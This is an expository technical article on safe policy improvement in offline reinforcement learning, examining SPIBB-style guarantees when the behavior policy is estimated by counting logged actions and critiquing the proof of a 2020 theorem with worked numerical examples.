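# Safe policy improvement when the behavior policy must be estimated from data

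## What the improvement guarantee assumes about the behavior policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions. A program observes the state of a system, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. The goal is to find a rule for picking actions that earns a high total reward. In the best-known form of reinforcement learning, the program learns by trying actions out. When experimenting on the live system is dangerous or slow, as in medical treatment or gas turbine control, offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log of past decisions instead.

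In offline reinforcement learning, nobody can try the new rule before it goes into use. Safe policy improvement instead offers a statistical guarantee that, with high probability, the new rule will do at least about as well as the rule that produced the logged data. The best-known method for getting this guarantee builds the new rule partly out of the old one. It therefore needs the old rule as an input, but nobody has that rule written down when the data record the decisions of doctors or farmers.

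### The setting and the criterion

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s,a) between −R_max and R_max, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. Its return in a process M is the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

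ρ(π, M) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

With γ = 0.95, a common choice in this literature, a reward twenty steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

The log consists of trajectories, each recording the state, action and reward at every step from a starting state to the end of the run. The behavior policy π_b is the rule that chose the logged actions. N(s,a) is the number of times action a occurs in state s in the log. The estimated model M̂ is the decision process whose transition probabilities and rewards are the averages in the log. If action a led to a certain next state in 30 of its 40 occurrences in state s, M̂ gives that transition a probability of 0.75.

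A baseline is the policy that the new one has to match, and here the baseline is always the behavior policy. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, write the requirement on a new policy π as

P( ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where M is the true process. The slack ζ is the loss of return that the guarantee tolerates, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If the baseline earns 0.40 and both ζ and δ are 0.05, the new policy may earn less than 0.35 for at most one log in twenty.

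Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the slack in the guarantee means the new policy need not improve on the baseline, and that the baseline must already be safe. A new policy that matches a dangerous baseline still meets the criterion.

### Why the best policy in the estimated model can be a bad one

The obvious way to use a log is to compute the policy with the highest return in M̂ and deploy it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) calls this Basic RL and tests it on a grid of 25 cells with four moves. A move goes in the requested direction 75% of the time and slips otherwise, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the far corner. The baseline had a return of 0.4, and the best possible policy had a return of 0.6. Over 100,000 repetitions,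 each with a fresh log, Basic RL beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, at times even from very large logs, although the problem has only 100 state-action pairs.

The baseline takes some actions very seldom, so even a large log contains some state-action pairs only once or twice. If a pair occurs once, the estimated model M̂ gives its observed outcome probability 1. If that outcome was a lucky slip, M̂ contains a reliable shortcut that does not exist in the real environment, and a policy chosen to maximize return in M̂ will take it.

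*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) had already bounded how far the policy that is optimal in M̂ can fall short of the truly optimal one. Let e(s,a) be the error in the estimated transition probabilities of a state-action pair, summed over next states. The shortfall is at most 2γR_max/(1−γ)² times the largest e(s,a). This bound is useless in practice because a single unobserved pair raises the largest error to 2, its maximum. Simão and colleagues note that at least one pair is almost always unobserved, even in very small tasks.

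### Baseline bootstrapping, step by step

Petrik and colleagues also outlined the remedy, which is to follow a learned policy where the model is accurate and fall back on the baseline elsewhere. They looked for the policy with the largest improvement that holds in every model compatible with the data, and proved that finding it is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Laroche and colleagues gave up that optimum for a method that runs about as fast as Basic RL. They call it safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), and the version with a proof is Π_b-SPIBB.

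1. Count the occurrences N(s,a) of every pair and build the estimated model M̂.
2. Choose a count threshold N∧, and mark as uncertain every pair that occurs fewer than N∧ times.
3. Freeze the uncertain pairs. The new policy must take each such action with exactly the baseline's probability, π(a|s) = π_b(a|s).
4. In each state, add up the baseline's probabilities for the remaining, well-observed actions, and give the whole sum to the one with the highest estimated value. The estimated value of an action is the return in M̂ from taking it and following the current policy afterwards.
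5. Recompute the values for the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing. The first round starts from π_b.

The loop converges to the policy with the highest return in M̂ among all policies that respect the freeze.

In this example, one state has four actions and a baseline π_b = (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05), and only the first two actions are well observed. The estimated values below are invented.

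| Action | Baseline probability | In the log | Estimated value | Basic RL | Π_b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | well observed | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | well observed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.15 | uncertain | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | uncertain | 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 |

Basic RL always chooses action 4, whose high estimated value may come from a single lucky run. SPIBB leaves actions 3 and 4 at their baseline probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05 and gives the remaining 0.8 to action 2, which has the higher estimated value of the two actions that are well covered in the log. If all four actions were uncertain, the new policy would copy the baseline in this state. If none were uncertain, SPIBB would always choose the action with the highest estimated value, as Basic RL does.

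The drawback of freezing is that the policy still takes action 3, which looks poor, 15% of the time. Laroche and colleagues therefore also tried a variant, Π_≤b-SPIBB, that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it. In the example, it would give 0.95 to action 2 and keep only the 0.05 on action 4. It did better than Π_b-SPIBB on both safety and average return in most of their experiments, but their proof does not cover it.

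### The bound and where it comes from

For Π_b-SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues prove that the criterion holds with probability at least 1 − δ and the slack

ζ = (4·V_max / (1−γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

V_max is an upper limit on the size of any policy's return. The factor 1/(1−γ) acts as a planning horizon, and small model errors can accumulate more over a longer horizon. The count threshold is under the square root, so requiring four times as many observations halves the first term. The logarithm includes the numbers of states |S| and actions |A| because the estimates for all state-action pairs have to be good at once. The bracket at the end is the gain over the baseline that the estimated model predicts for the new policy. It is never negative, because the baseline satisfies the freeze constraint and so belongs to the set of policies that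 SPIBB searches. A large enough predicted gain would make ζ negative, which would certify a strict improvement.

The uncertain pairs add nothing to the slack because the proof redescribes the process. In this description, a decision occurs only when the new policy picks a well-observed action. Any frozen actions between that decision and the next count as part of its random outcome. The log contains at least N∧ samples of each such decision. These samples are valid because the new policy takes frozen actions with the same probabilities as the behavior policy did in the log. With probability 1 − δ, the error of the redescribed model is then below η, the root in the formula. A policy's return in M̂ is therefore off by at most 2ηV_max/(1−γ). This error enters once for the new policy and once for the baseline, which accounts for the 4.

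The redescription is valid only if π_b itself generated the log, a condition stated in a footnote to the proof. Laroche and colleagues tested what happens when this condition fails by generating logs on the same grid with uniformly random moves while keeping the old baseline for the freeze. SPIBB still clearly outperformed its competitors, but it was no longer completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the log contained 20 trajectories or fewer. The condition matters for estimated baselines because a policy fitted to a log will generally differ a little from the one that generated it.

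*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much data the bound requires for Wet Chicken, a benchmark with 25 states and five actions in which a boater tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. For a slack of 8 with δ = 0.05, leaving out the predicted gain, the paper reports a threshold of 1,832,114 visits per state-action pair. That figure results from substituting 0.95 for δ in the formula, and using 0.05 gives about 2.07 million. Even a slack of 8 allows a large loss. The baseline earned 29.5, so the guaranteed return would be only 21.5, close to the 20.7 earned by choosing actions at random.

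Scholl and colleagues tuned the threshold for performance on the same benchmark and chose N∧ = 7. At that value, the first term of the bound is roughly 4,350, although no return in the problem exceeds 80.

The 2^|S| term in the formula raises the required threshold most, making it grow in proportion to the number of states. The term allows for every action leading to every state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes it by treating each transition as a chain of two-way choices, so that the threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The change is confined to the proof, so the algorithm stays the same. For 100 states, four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1, the original formula requires about 100 million observations of each state-action pair, and the improved versions still require more than 10 million.

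Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, still list the 2023 result as the tightest known bound on the slack. They also note that in practice people pick N∧ and δ by hand and compute the resulting ζ. So at those thresholds, the case for SPIBB's safety rests on experiments. The theorem identifies which errors matter and how they combine.

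### The soft version

SPIBB treats a pair with N∧ − 1 observations as untouchable and a pair with N∧ as fully open. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the cut-off with a budget. In their method, Soft-SPIBB, the new policy must satisfy, in every state s,

Σ_a e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s,a) is an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s,a), and ε is a budget that the user sets. Changing the probability of a rare action uses much more of the budget than changing that of a common one by the same amount.

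Suppose the errors for the four actions above are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the budget is 0.1. The policy (0.85, 0, 0.15, 0) uses 0.035 + 0.03 + 0 + 0.025 = 0.09 of the budget, so Soft-SPIBB allows it. Π_b-SPIBB would forbid it because it reduces the probability of action 4 to zero. SPIBB is a special case of the soft rule, with the error set to infinity on uncertain pairs and to ε/2 everywhere else. The probability changes in one state add up to at most 2, so the budget then places no limit on shifting probability among the well-observed actions.

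Nadjahi and colleagues' safety proof for the general algorithm assumes that the error bound does not grow too much, on average, from one state-action pair to the next. Scholl and colleagues showed that this does not always hold, using an example in which a single state has one action that leads to n end states with equal probability. Each end state receives about 1/n of the visits, so its error bound is about √n times larger. For any γ above 0.71, two end states are enough to violate the assumption. Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by requiring the new policy's actions to be at least as good on average as the baseline's, judged by the returns in the log. With that condition, and if the logged returns for each pair are independent, the slack is ε·G_max/(1−γ), where G_max is the largest possible absolute value of the discounted return in a single run.

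### Three jobs for one policy

These methods use the baseline in three ways. It supplies the frozen probabilities (0.15 and 0.05 in the example), determines how much probability the algorithm may move (0.8 in the example), and is the policy that the guarantee compares the new policy against, through the term ρ(π_b, M) in the criterion.

The comparison requires the least of these, only the baseline's return. Because the baseline produced the log, the average return of the logged trajectories estimates this value without any knowledge of action probabilities. Laroche and colleagues observe that some other safe improvement methods also assume only that the baseline's performance is known, not the policy itself.

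Freezing, by contrast, requires the baseline's probability for each uncertain action in each state, and these state-action pairs are by definition the ones with few observations. The probability left to reassign is one minus the sum of the frozen probabilities, so any error in that sum carries over to it. Π_b-SPIBB does not depend on how the baseline divided its probability among the well-observed actions, only on their total. Soft-SPIBB depends on that division too, because its constraint includes the baseline's probability for every action.

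Whether these probabilities are available depends on who or what made the logged decisions. If software made them, its developer can usually look up the probabilities. Laroche and colleagues consider a policy trained in a simulator and then run in the real environment, or a system that experts designed by hand and now want to optimize, as happens with dialogue systems. Nadjahi and colleagues call known probabilities the common case, arguing that most logs come from an earlier system with an earlier algorithm. Their examples are dialogue, robotics and pharmaceutical treatment.

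A year later, two of the same researchers, writing with Simão, used nearly the same fields to argue the opposite. They list dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests and crop management, and add the medical sector, as applications where people supervise the data collection and the baseline remains unknown. Such logs typically record what the person observed and did, but not the probabilities of the actions the person might have taken instead. The two lists are compatible, since a dialogue log can come from a scripted program or a human operator.

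Most work on SPIBB still assumes a known baseline. Engelen and colleagues define the problem as computing a better policy from a dataset and the behavior policy. Galesloot and colleagues also assume a known baseline, but note that one can drop this assumption by estimating the policy from the log, as Simão and colleagues did by counting how often each action occurs in each state.

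## Estimating the baseline by counting actions: the 2020 theorem

The simplest way to recover an unknown policy is to count its decisions. Simão and colleagues take the estimated baseline π̂_b to be the share of each action among the logged decisions in a state:

π̂_b(a|s) = N(s,a) / N(s) if N(s) > 0, and 1/|A| otherwise

The estimated probability of action a in state s is N(s,a)/N(s), where N(s,a) is the number of times a was logged in s and N(s) is the number of logged decisions in s. In a state that never occurs in the log, every action gets the same probability. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning that no other policy gives the logged actions a higher probability. Each state is estimated separately, so a thousand decisions in one state do not improve the estimate in a similar state. The method is still in use. Galesloot and colleagues computed the baseline this way in all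 their experiments.

### What SPIBB copies when the baseline comes from counts

In the four-action state of the previous section, the behavior policy was (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05). Suppose the log contains 20 decisions in that state: 11 for action 1, 7 for action 2, 2 for action 3 and none for action 4. In 36% of logs with 20 decisions, an action with probability 0.05 never appears. With a count threshold of N∧ = 5, the first two actions are well observed, and action 2 again has the higher estimated value of the two.

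| Action | True probability | Count | Estimated probability | SPIBB with π_b | SPIBB with π̂_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The frozen probabilities now add up to 0.10 instead of 0.20, and the difference goes to action 2. The policy no longer takes action 4. In general, in a state that occurs in the log, SPIBB with a counted baseline takes only actions logged in that state. It can reach an unlogged state only when a logged action has an outcome that is missing from the log, and it then chooses an action uniformly at random.

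In busy states the copying does little damage. If a state has 1,000 logged decisions, an uncertain action accounts for at most 4 of them, so SPIBB copies a probability of at most 0.004. Rarely visited states are the problem. A state with fewer than N∧ decisions cannot have a single well-observed action, so SPIBB copies the raw frequencies of all of them. (With four actions and a threshold of 5, even 16 decisions may not be enough, since each action may have four.)

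If the log contains only one decision in a state, that action has an estimated frequency of 1, and the new policy takes it every time. In the example, the behavior policy takes action 4 with probability 5%, so the new policy always takes action 4 in 5% of the logs that contain a single decision in that state. Even with two decisions, both are the same action in 36.5% of cases, and the estimated behavior policy is still deterministic.

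Suppose action 4 is a medication error that the doctors make in 5% of the cases that look like this state. The counted baseline makes it either always or never. The two rates would match when averaged over many logs, but a hospital has only one log. Large state spaces will have many such states. Galesloot and colleagues used the counted estimate on benchmarks including a version of the video game Pacman with about 118,000 states, where they set the threshold to 3. In any state with one or two logged decisions, the counted baseline then either always chooses the same action or splits evenly between two.

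### The theorem

Simão and colleagues start from an algorithm that satisfies the safety criterion when it receives the true baseline, with slack ζ and failure probability δ. Their Theorem 3.2 concerns the same algorithm when it receives π̂_b instead. According to the theorem, the new policy still meets the criterion against the true behavior policy, with the larger values

δ̂ = δ + 2δ′

ζ̂ = ζ + (2·R_max / (1−γ)) · √( (3·|S|·|A| + 4·log(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

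N is the number of trajectories in the log, and δ′ is the user's chosen failure probability for the estimation. Lowering δ′ adds very little to the extra slack because δ′ enters through a logarithm. With 50 states and 4 actions, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the extra slack by little more than 1%.

The theorem covers any algorithm with a guarantee of its own, and Simão and colleagues apply it to both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB. But Soft-SPIBB has no sound ζ to start from, because Scholl and colleagues showed that its safety proof depends on an assumption that can fail. They list the 2020 paper among those that repeat the claim of provable safety. They also checked the assumption on the kind of randomly generated decision process that Simão and colleagues use in their tests. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and log for which it held at every state-action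 pair. What follows is therefore mainly about Π_b-SPIBB.

### The proof

The proof inserts the estimated baseline between the two policies in the criterion. Write π_new for the policy that the algorithm returns when it receives π̂_b. Then

ρ(π_new, M) − ρ(π_b, M) = [ ρ(π_new, M) − ρ(π̂_b, M) ] + [ ρ(π̂_b, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ]

The first bracket compares the new policy with the estimated baseline. Simão and colleagues bound it by applying the algorithm's original guarantee, treating π̂_b as the policy that produced the log. This step contributes −ζ, with failure probability δ.

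The second bracket is the loss from running the estimated baseline instead of the true one. The proof bounds this loss by writing returns in terms of visits to state-action pairs. Let d_π(s,a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. A policy's return is the sum of d_π(s,a)·R(s,a) over all pairs, so the returns of two policies differ by at most R_max times the sum of the absolute differences in their visits.

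The proof must still bound the total difference between the visits of π̂_b and those of π_b. It compares both with d_log, the discounted visits in the log, averaged over its trajectories. By the triangle inequality, the total difference is at most the distance from π_b's visits to d_log plus the distance from π̂_b's visits to d_log.

For the distance from π_b to the log, the paper has a lemma:

P( (1−γ) · Σ |d_π_b − d_log| ≥ x ) ≤ (2^(|S||A|) − 2) · exp(−N·x²/2)

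For any set of state-action pairs, the share of a trajectory's discounted time spent in the set lies between 0 and 1, so replacing one of the N trajectories changes the average share by at most 1/N. McDiarmid's inequality applies to functions of independent inputs that no single input can change much. Here it limits the probability that the average share exceeds its expected value by x/2 or more. The total difference is twice the largest such excess over all sets. With 200 pairs there are 2²⁰⁰ sets, and the lemma adds up the probabilities for all of them except the empty set and the full one, for which the excess is always zero.

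Setting the right-hand side to δ′ and solving for x gives the square root in the theorem. The exact coefficient of |S||A| is 4·log 2, or about 2.77, which the paper rounds up to 3.

The paper uses the same bound again for the distance from π̂_b to the log, which gives the factor of 2 in front of R_max. The original guarantee can fail with probability δ and each of the two visit bounds with probability δ′, so by the union bound, the chance that at least one fails is at most δ + 2δ′.

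### Why the extra term depends only on the number of trajectories

The count threshold N∧ does not appear in the extra term, so changing the threshold cannot reduce that term. With a known baseline, setting the threshold so high that every pair is uncertain makes SPIBB return π_b itself, which loses nothing. With an estimated baseline, the same setting returns π̂_b, and the whole difference between π̂_b and π_b remains. Simão and colleagues consider this expected. If a setting could remove the term, one could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to improve on that policy.

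At the opposite extreme, every state-action pair has enough observations. Laroche and colleagues note that the best policy in the estimated model M̂ is then within ζ of the best policy in the true process. It is therefore at most ζ worse than any baseline, known or not, so the behavior policy does not need to be estimated. The theorem still adds the full extra term in this case. Errors in π̂_b can do harm only through uncertain pairs, but the formula does not account for how many there are.

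The theorem's N counts trajectories rather than single decisions because the lemma requires independent samples, and each state on a trajectory depends on the ones before it. Simão and colleagues note that a huge number of samples from a few trajectories may still leave a high variance. This is true of the visits in the log, but not obviously of the estimated baseline, which depends on the log only through action frequencies. If the behavior policy depends only on the current state, its choices on successive visits to a state are independent draws, even within one trajectory. A single run with 10,000 visits to every state would therefore be enough to estimate each action probability to within about one percentage point, even though N would be 1. Bounds based on the error in each state can use such data.

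Simão and colleagues also compare how the two parts of the slack grow. The extra term grows with the square root of the number of actions, while the original SPIBB term grows only with the logarithm of that number, and they warn that this faster growth may cause issues in some problems. The extra term's direct dependence on the horizon 1/(1−γ) is linear. But when the total number of logged steps is fixed, longer trajectories also mean fewer of them, so the term grows roughly as the horizon to the power 1.5. The SPIBB term can grow as the square of the horizon.

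### The size of the extra slack

With 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.05, the numerator under the root is 600 + 12 = 612, and the factor in front is 40. Returns lie between −20 and 20, so the returns of two policies can differ by at most 40.

| Trajectories N | Extra slack |
|---|---|
| 100 | 70 |
| 306 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 22 |
| 2,000 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 7 |
| 122,000 | 2 |
| 490,000 | 1 |

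With 100 trajectories, the theorem's bound on the loss is larger than any loss that could occur. If δ is also 0.05, even this bound has a failure probability of 0.15. The extra term drops below the largest possible difference only when N exceeds about 1.5 times the number of state-action pairs, whatever the discount factor and reward scale. For a problem as large as the Pacman benchmark, with 118,000 states and 4 actions, that threshold is about 700,000 trajectories.

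The 50 states and 4 actions match the random test processes in the 2020 paper. Their only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so every return lies between 0 and 1, and a slack of 2 allows any result. A slack of 0.1 would require about 49 million trajectories, while the largest logs in those tests had 2,000.

The original SPIBB bound has the same problem even without an estimated baseline. In the same process, with the threshold N∧ = 7 from the paper's tests, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first term of its slack is already about 280. Reducing that term to 1 would take a threshold of roughly 560,000 observations per pair, compared with 490,000 trajectories for the extra term. A log large enough to make the original guarantee meaningful may well be large enough for the estimation too. For logs of ordinary size, neither part of the bound is informative, and the interesting question is whether the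 theorem has the right form, with a penalty for not knowing the policy that shrinks as 1/√N and is otherwise separate from the algorithm.

That depends on two steps which the paper argues in words.

### Applying the original guarantee to the estimated baseline

The bound on the first bracket needs the original SPIBB guarantee to hold for the estimated baseline π̂_b. Simão and colleagues argue that it does because π̂_b "was more likely to generate the dataset" than the true baseline, so it can be treated as a potential behavior policy.

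But the guarantee applies to repeated logs from a fixed policy. If that policy generates many logs and SPIBB is run on each, the result is good enough for at least a fraction 1 − δ of them. π̂_b is not fixed, since it changes with every log, and it generated none of them. Its high likelihood does not help, because π̂_b is by construction the likeliest source of every possible log, including the misleading ones that make up the fraction δ. For example, when a state has one logged decision and the action taken has a true probability of 0.3, π̂_b gives that action a probability of 1, and would do so even if the record were a fluke.

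The gap is visible in the original proof, which treats frozen actions as part of each decision's random outcome. The logged samples are therefore valid only if the frozen probabilities are those of the policy that generated the log.

When the baseline is estimated, the samples in the log come from the true behavior policy π_b, not from the estimate π̂_b. In the four-action state, π_b took actions 3 and 4 with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, but the new policy will take them with probabilities of 0.10 and 0. Collecting more samples of a particular decision doesn't remove the mismatch, because their average approaches the result of continuing with π_b, and the proof requires the result of continuing with π̂_b.

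The second bracket measures the distance between the two baselines only for the states that those baselines visit, so it does not cover this mismatch. The new policy can go elsewhere. If it enters a rarely logged state fifty times as often as the behavior policy did, an error in the copied frequencies there counts fifty times as much, and the theorem does not account for that.

Splitting the log, a common remedy when an estimate and a test share data, would solve only part of the problem. If half of the trajectories were used to estimate π̂_b and the other half to build M̂, the estimated baseline could be treated as fixed when analyzing the second half, but those trajectories would still come from π_b rather than π̂_b.

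The repaired version of Soft-SPIBB has the same requirement. Scholl and colleagues stress in their central lemma that the random quantity is a dataset generated by the behavior policy. Their algorithm judges actions by logged returns, which estimate an action's value when π_b makes the later decisions.

Simão and colleagues suggest that other estimates, such as those using Bayesian priors, should also work as long as the resulting policy could have generated the dataset. This condition is too weak. Laroche and colleagues' grid experiment with mismatched data is a counterexample of sorts. The baseline there gave every action a positive probability, so it could have generated the log of random moves, but SPIBB still lost some of its safety. A counted estimate is much closer to the true policy than that baseline was to random moves, so the step may well be true with a somewhat larger slack,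 but it has no proof as it stands.

### The bound that relies on "positive correlation"

The other doubtful step is the second use of the lemma, to bound the distance between the visits of π̂_b and those in the log. The lemma applies to a policy and a log which that policy produced, whereas π̂_b was estimated from the log. Simão and colleagues concede that π̂_b and the log are dependent, but call the dependence a positive correlation. They argue that it makes the distance smaller than for an independent log of the same size, so a bound that assumes independence is safe.

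The intuition holds in simple cases. If every trajectory consists of one decision in one state, π̂_b reproduces the logged frequencies exactly and the distance is zero. If the behavior policy is deterministic, π̂_b equals π_b in every visited state, so the distance is the one the lemma already bounds, ignoring states missing from the log.

No argument covers the cases in between. The theorem requires a bound that fails in at most a fraction δ′ of logs, and a positive correlation doesn't guarantee one, because it might make the distance smaller on average but leave the worst logs as bad as before. Apart from dependence, another obstacle is that the log is sampled from π_b rather than π̂_b.

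The deterministic case also shows that comparing π̂_b with π_b through the log makes the bound looser than necessary. One visit to a state is enough to copy a deterministic policy there, so once the log contains every state, the true loss from estimation is zero. The theorem's bound still includes the full extra term. Visits in a log vary because both the policy's choices and the process's transitions are random. Only the randomness in the choices matters for comparing π̂_b with π_b, since both run in the same true process. But the proof measures each policy against the log, so the bound also includes the randomness in the transitions, twice.

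The 2020 theorem can apparently be compared directly with later results on behavior cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats cloning with the logarithmic loss, which in a finite problem amounts to counting actions, as maximum likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole trajectories. This covers policies that choose at random. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives the resulting bound for a finite set of n_Π candidate policies that includes the true one. With N trajectories, the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectory distributions of the clone and the original is at most 12·log(n_Π/δ)/N. (The Hellinger distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and a small value forces the expected visits to be close.) The trajectory length does not appear in the bound.

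The possible action probabilities in a table form an infinite set. For such sets, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives a version of the result that replaces the number of policies with the number needed to approximate them all. For a table with 50 states and 4 actions, which has 150 free probabilities, this should give an error that shrinks like the one in the theorem, up to logarithmic factors. So the second bracket is probably about the right size, and proving this would not require the correlation argument. These results do not help bound the first bracket, where the new policy, not the clone, determines which states the system visits.

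The doctoral thesis *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) includes this work as a chapter. It restates the 2020 lemma and theorem with the same constants, and keeps the likelihood argument and the positive correlation almost word for word.

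## How cloning error turns into lost return

Any method that uses the estimated baseline π̂_b in place of the behavior policy π_b must account for the cloning gap, which is the difference between their returns, ρ(π_b, M) − ρ(π̂_b, M). The 2020 theorem bounds this gap by comparing each policy's visits with the log. Comparing the two policies directly, state by state, gives a bound that is easier to interpret and shows how it depends on the length of a run.

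### The performance difference lemma

The comparison rests on an exact identity, the performance difference lemma. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, trace it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). For a discounted process it is

ρ(π_b, M) − ρ(π̂_b, M) = Σ_s d(s) · Σ_a [ π_b(a|s) − π̂_b(a|s) ] · Q̂(s,a)

Here d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s under π_b, and Q̂(s,a) is the return in the true process from taking action a in state s and then following the estimated baseline.

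The proof replaces π̂_b with π_b one decision at a time. It uses a mixed policy that follows π_b for the first k decisions and π̂_b from then on. At k = 0 this is the estimated baseline, and as k grows it approaches the behavior policy. Going from k to k + 1 changes a single decision. All earlier decisions follow π_b and all later ones follow π̂_b, so the return changes by γᵏ times the inner sum, averaged over the states that π_b reaches after k steps. Summing these changes over all k gives the identity.

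The distance between the two policies in a state is TV(s) = ½ · Σ_a |π_b(a|s) − π̂_b(a|s)|, the total variation distance. It is the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one policy into the other. If the returns from all states lie in a range of width G, the inner sum is at most G · TV(s). The discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ), so

cloning gap ≤ G/(1−γ) · (average of TV(s) over the states that π_b visits)

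With γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1, an average distance of 0.01 can cost at most 0.2.

Viano and colleagues swap the two policies in this identity, averaging over the states that the clone visits and multiplying by the values of the original policy. Both versions are exact, but the one above suits a fixed log because the log is a sample of the states that π_b visits.

### The bound for counted estimates

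With a counted baseline, the distance in a state depends on N(s), the number of decisions logged there. If those decisions are independent draws from π_b, each estimated probability has a standard deviation of √(π_b(a|s)·(1−π_b(a|s))/N(s)). Adding these up over the actions and halving the sum limits the average distance:

E[ TV(s) ] ≤ ½ · √( (|A|−1) / N(s) )

For four actions, this limit on the average distance is 0.19 after 20 decisions and 0.087 after 100. In the earlier example with 20 logged decisions, the actual distance was 0.10. A limit that holds in 95% of logs, instead of on average, is about twice as large. The larger limit follows from applying the argument behind Simão and colleagues' lemma to the actions in one state.

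Rarely visited states add little to the cloning gap. In a log of 10,000 decisions, a state with one logged decision may have a distance near 1, but its weight in the average is only about 0.0001. (The new policy may visit that state far more often, which is a problem for the rest of the guarantee.) If the counts are in line with each state's share of the discounted visits, and the log contains T decisions in all, the average gap is at most

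G/(2(1−γ)) · √( |S|·(|A|−1) / T )

For 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and G = 1, reducing this slack to 0.1 takes 1.5 million decisions. The 2020 theorem needed 49 million trajectories for the same slack, though its bound holds with high probability. The new figure is smaller mainly because the new bound uses the range of the return, G. If we know only that each reward is bounded by R_max, G can be as large as 2R_max/(1−γ), which is 40 here when R_max = 1. The horizon 1/(1−γ) then enters the new bound twice, but the theorem's extra slack only once.

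### Compounding errors

The squared horizon reflects how errors compound in practice when a cloned policy runs. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a small error moves a robot into a state that is unlikely under the demonstrations, where the policy has to act on unfamiliar observations and makes further errors. A baseline estimated from counts is an extreme case, since it acts at random in every state missing from the log.

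The average distance does not include errors in states that π_b does not visit. These errors enter the lemma through Q̂, so one wrong action loses a lot of return if the clone performs badly after it.

Suppose the behavior policy is deterministic and earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the clone takes a wrong action with probability 1% in each state the behavior policy visits. The lost return depends on what happens after a wrong action.

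| | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one wrong action | 9.6% | 63% |
| Average loss if a wrong action costs one reward and the run then continues normally | 0.1 of 10 | 1 of 100 |
| Average loss if all rewards stop at the first wrong action | 0.53 of 10 | 37 of 100 |

The loss stays at 1% of the total when the run recovers, but when it does not, a run ten times as long loses seventy times as much. The lemma gives upper limits of the same order for the case without recovery. A wrong action forfeits at most the rewards from that step on, so the loss is at most 0.01·(10 + 9 + … + 1) = 0.55 for 10 steps and 50.5 for 100. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* cites a three-state process from Ross and Bagnell (2010) in which the loss does grow with the square of the horizon.

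The standard remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. It runs the clone, records what the original decision maker would do in the states the clone reached, adds those answers to the data and retrains the clone. This is impossible with a fixed log, and in a hospital it would mean letting an untested clone treat patients.

### Why longer runs need not be worse

In the table, the error per step is 1% for both run lengths. Whether that is realistic depends on how the clone learns.

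The older analysis measures cloning error by counting wrong actions. For a clone chosen from n_Π candidate policies using N trajectories, the error per step is of order log(n_Π/δ)/N. Longer trajectories do not reduce this error, because the steps within a trajectory depend on one another. Multiplying the error by the number of steps H and by G gives a loss in return of order G·H·log(n_Π/δ)/N.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* removes the factor H by changing the loss function. The logarithmic loss charges the clone log(1/π(a|s)) for each logged action, and minimizing the total is the maximum likelihood fit over whole runs from the previous section. The paper defines the squared Hellinger distance D² between two distributions with densities p and q as the integral of (√p − √q)². In its version of the bound, if the true policy is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ

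D² ≤ 2 · log(n_Π/δ) / N

For a deterministic behavior policy, the cloning gap is at most 4·G·D². Combining this with the bound on D gives a loss of at most 8·G·log(2n_Π/δ)/N, in which the length of the run does not appear.

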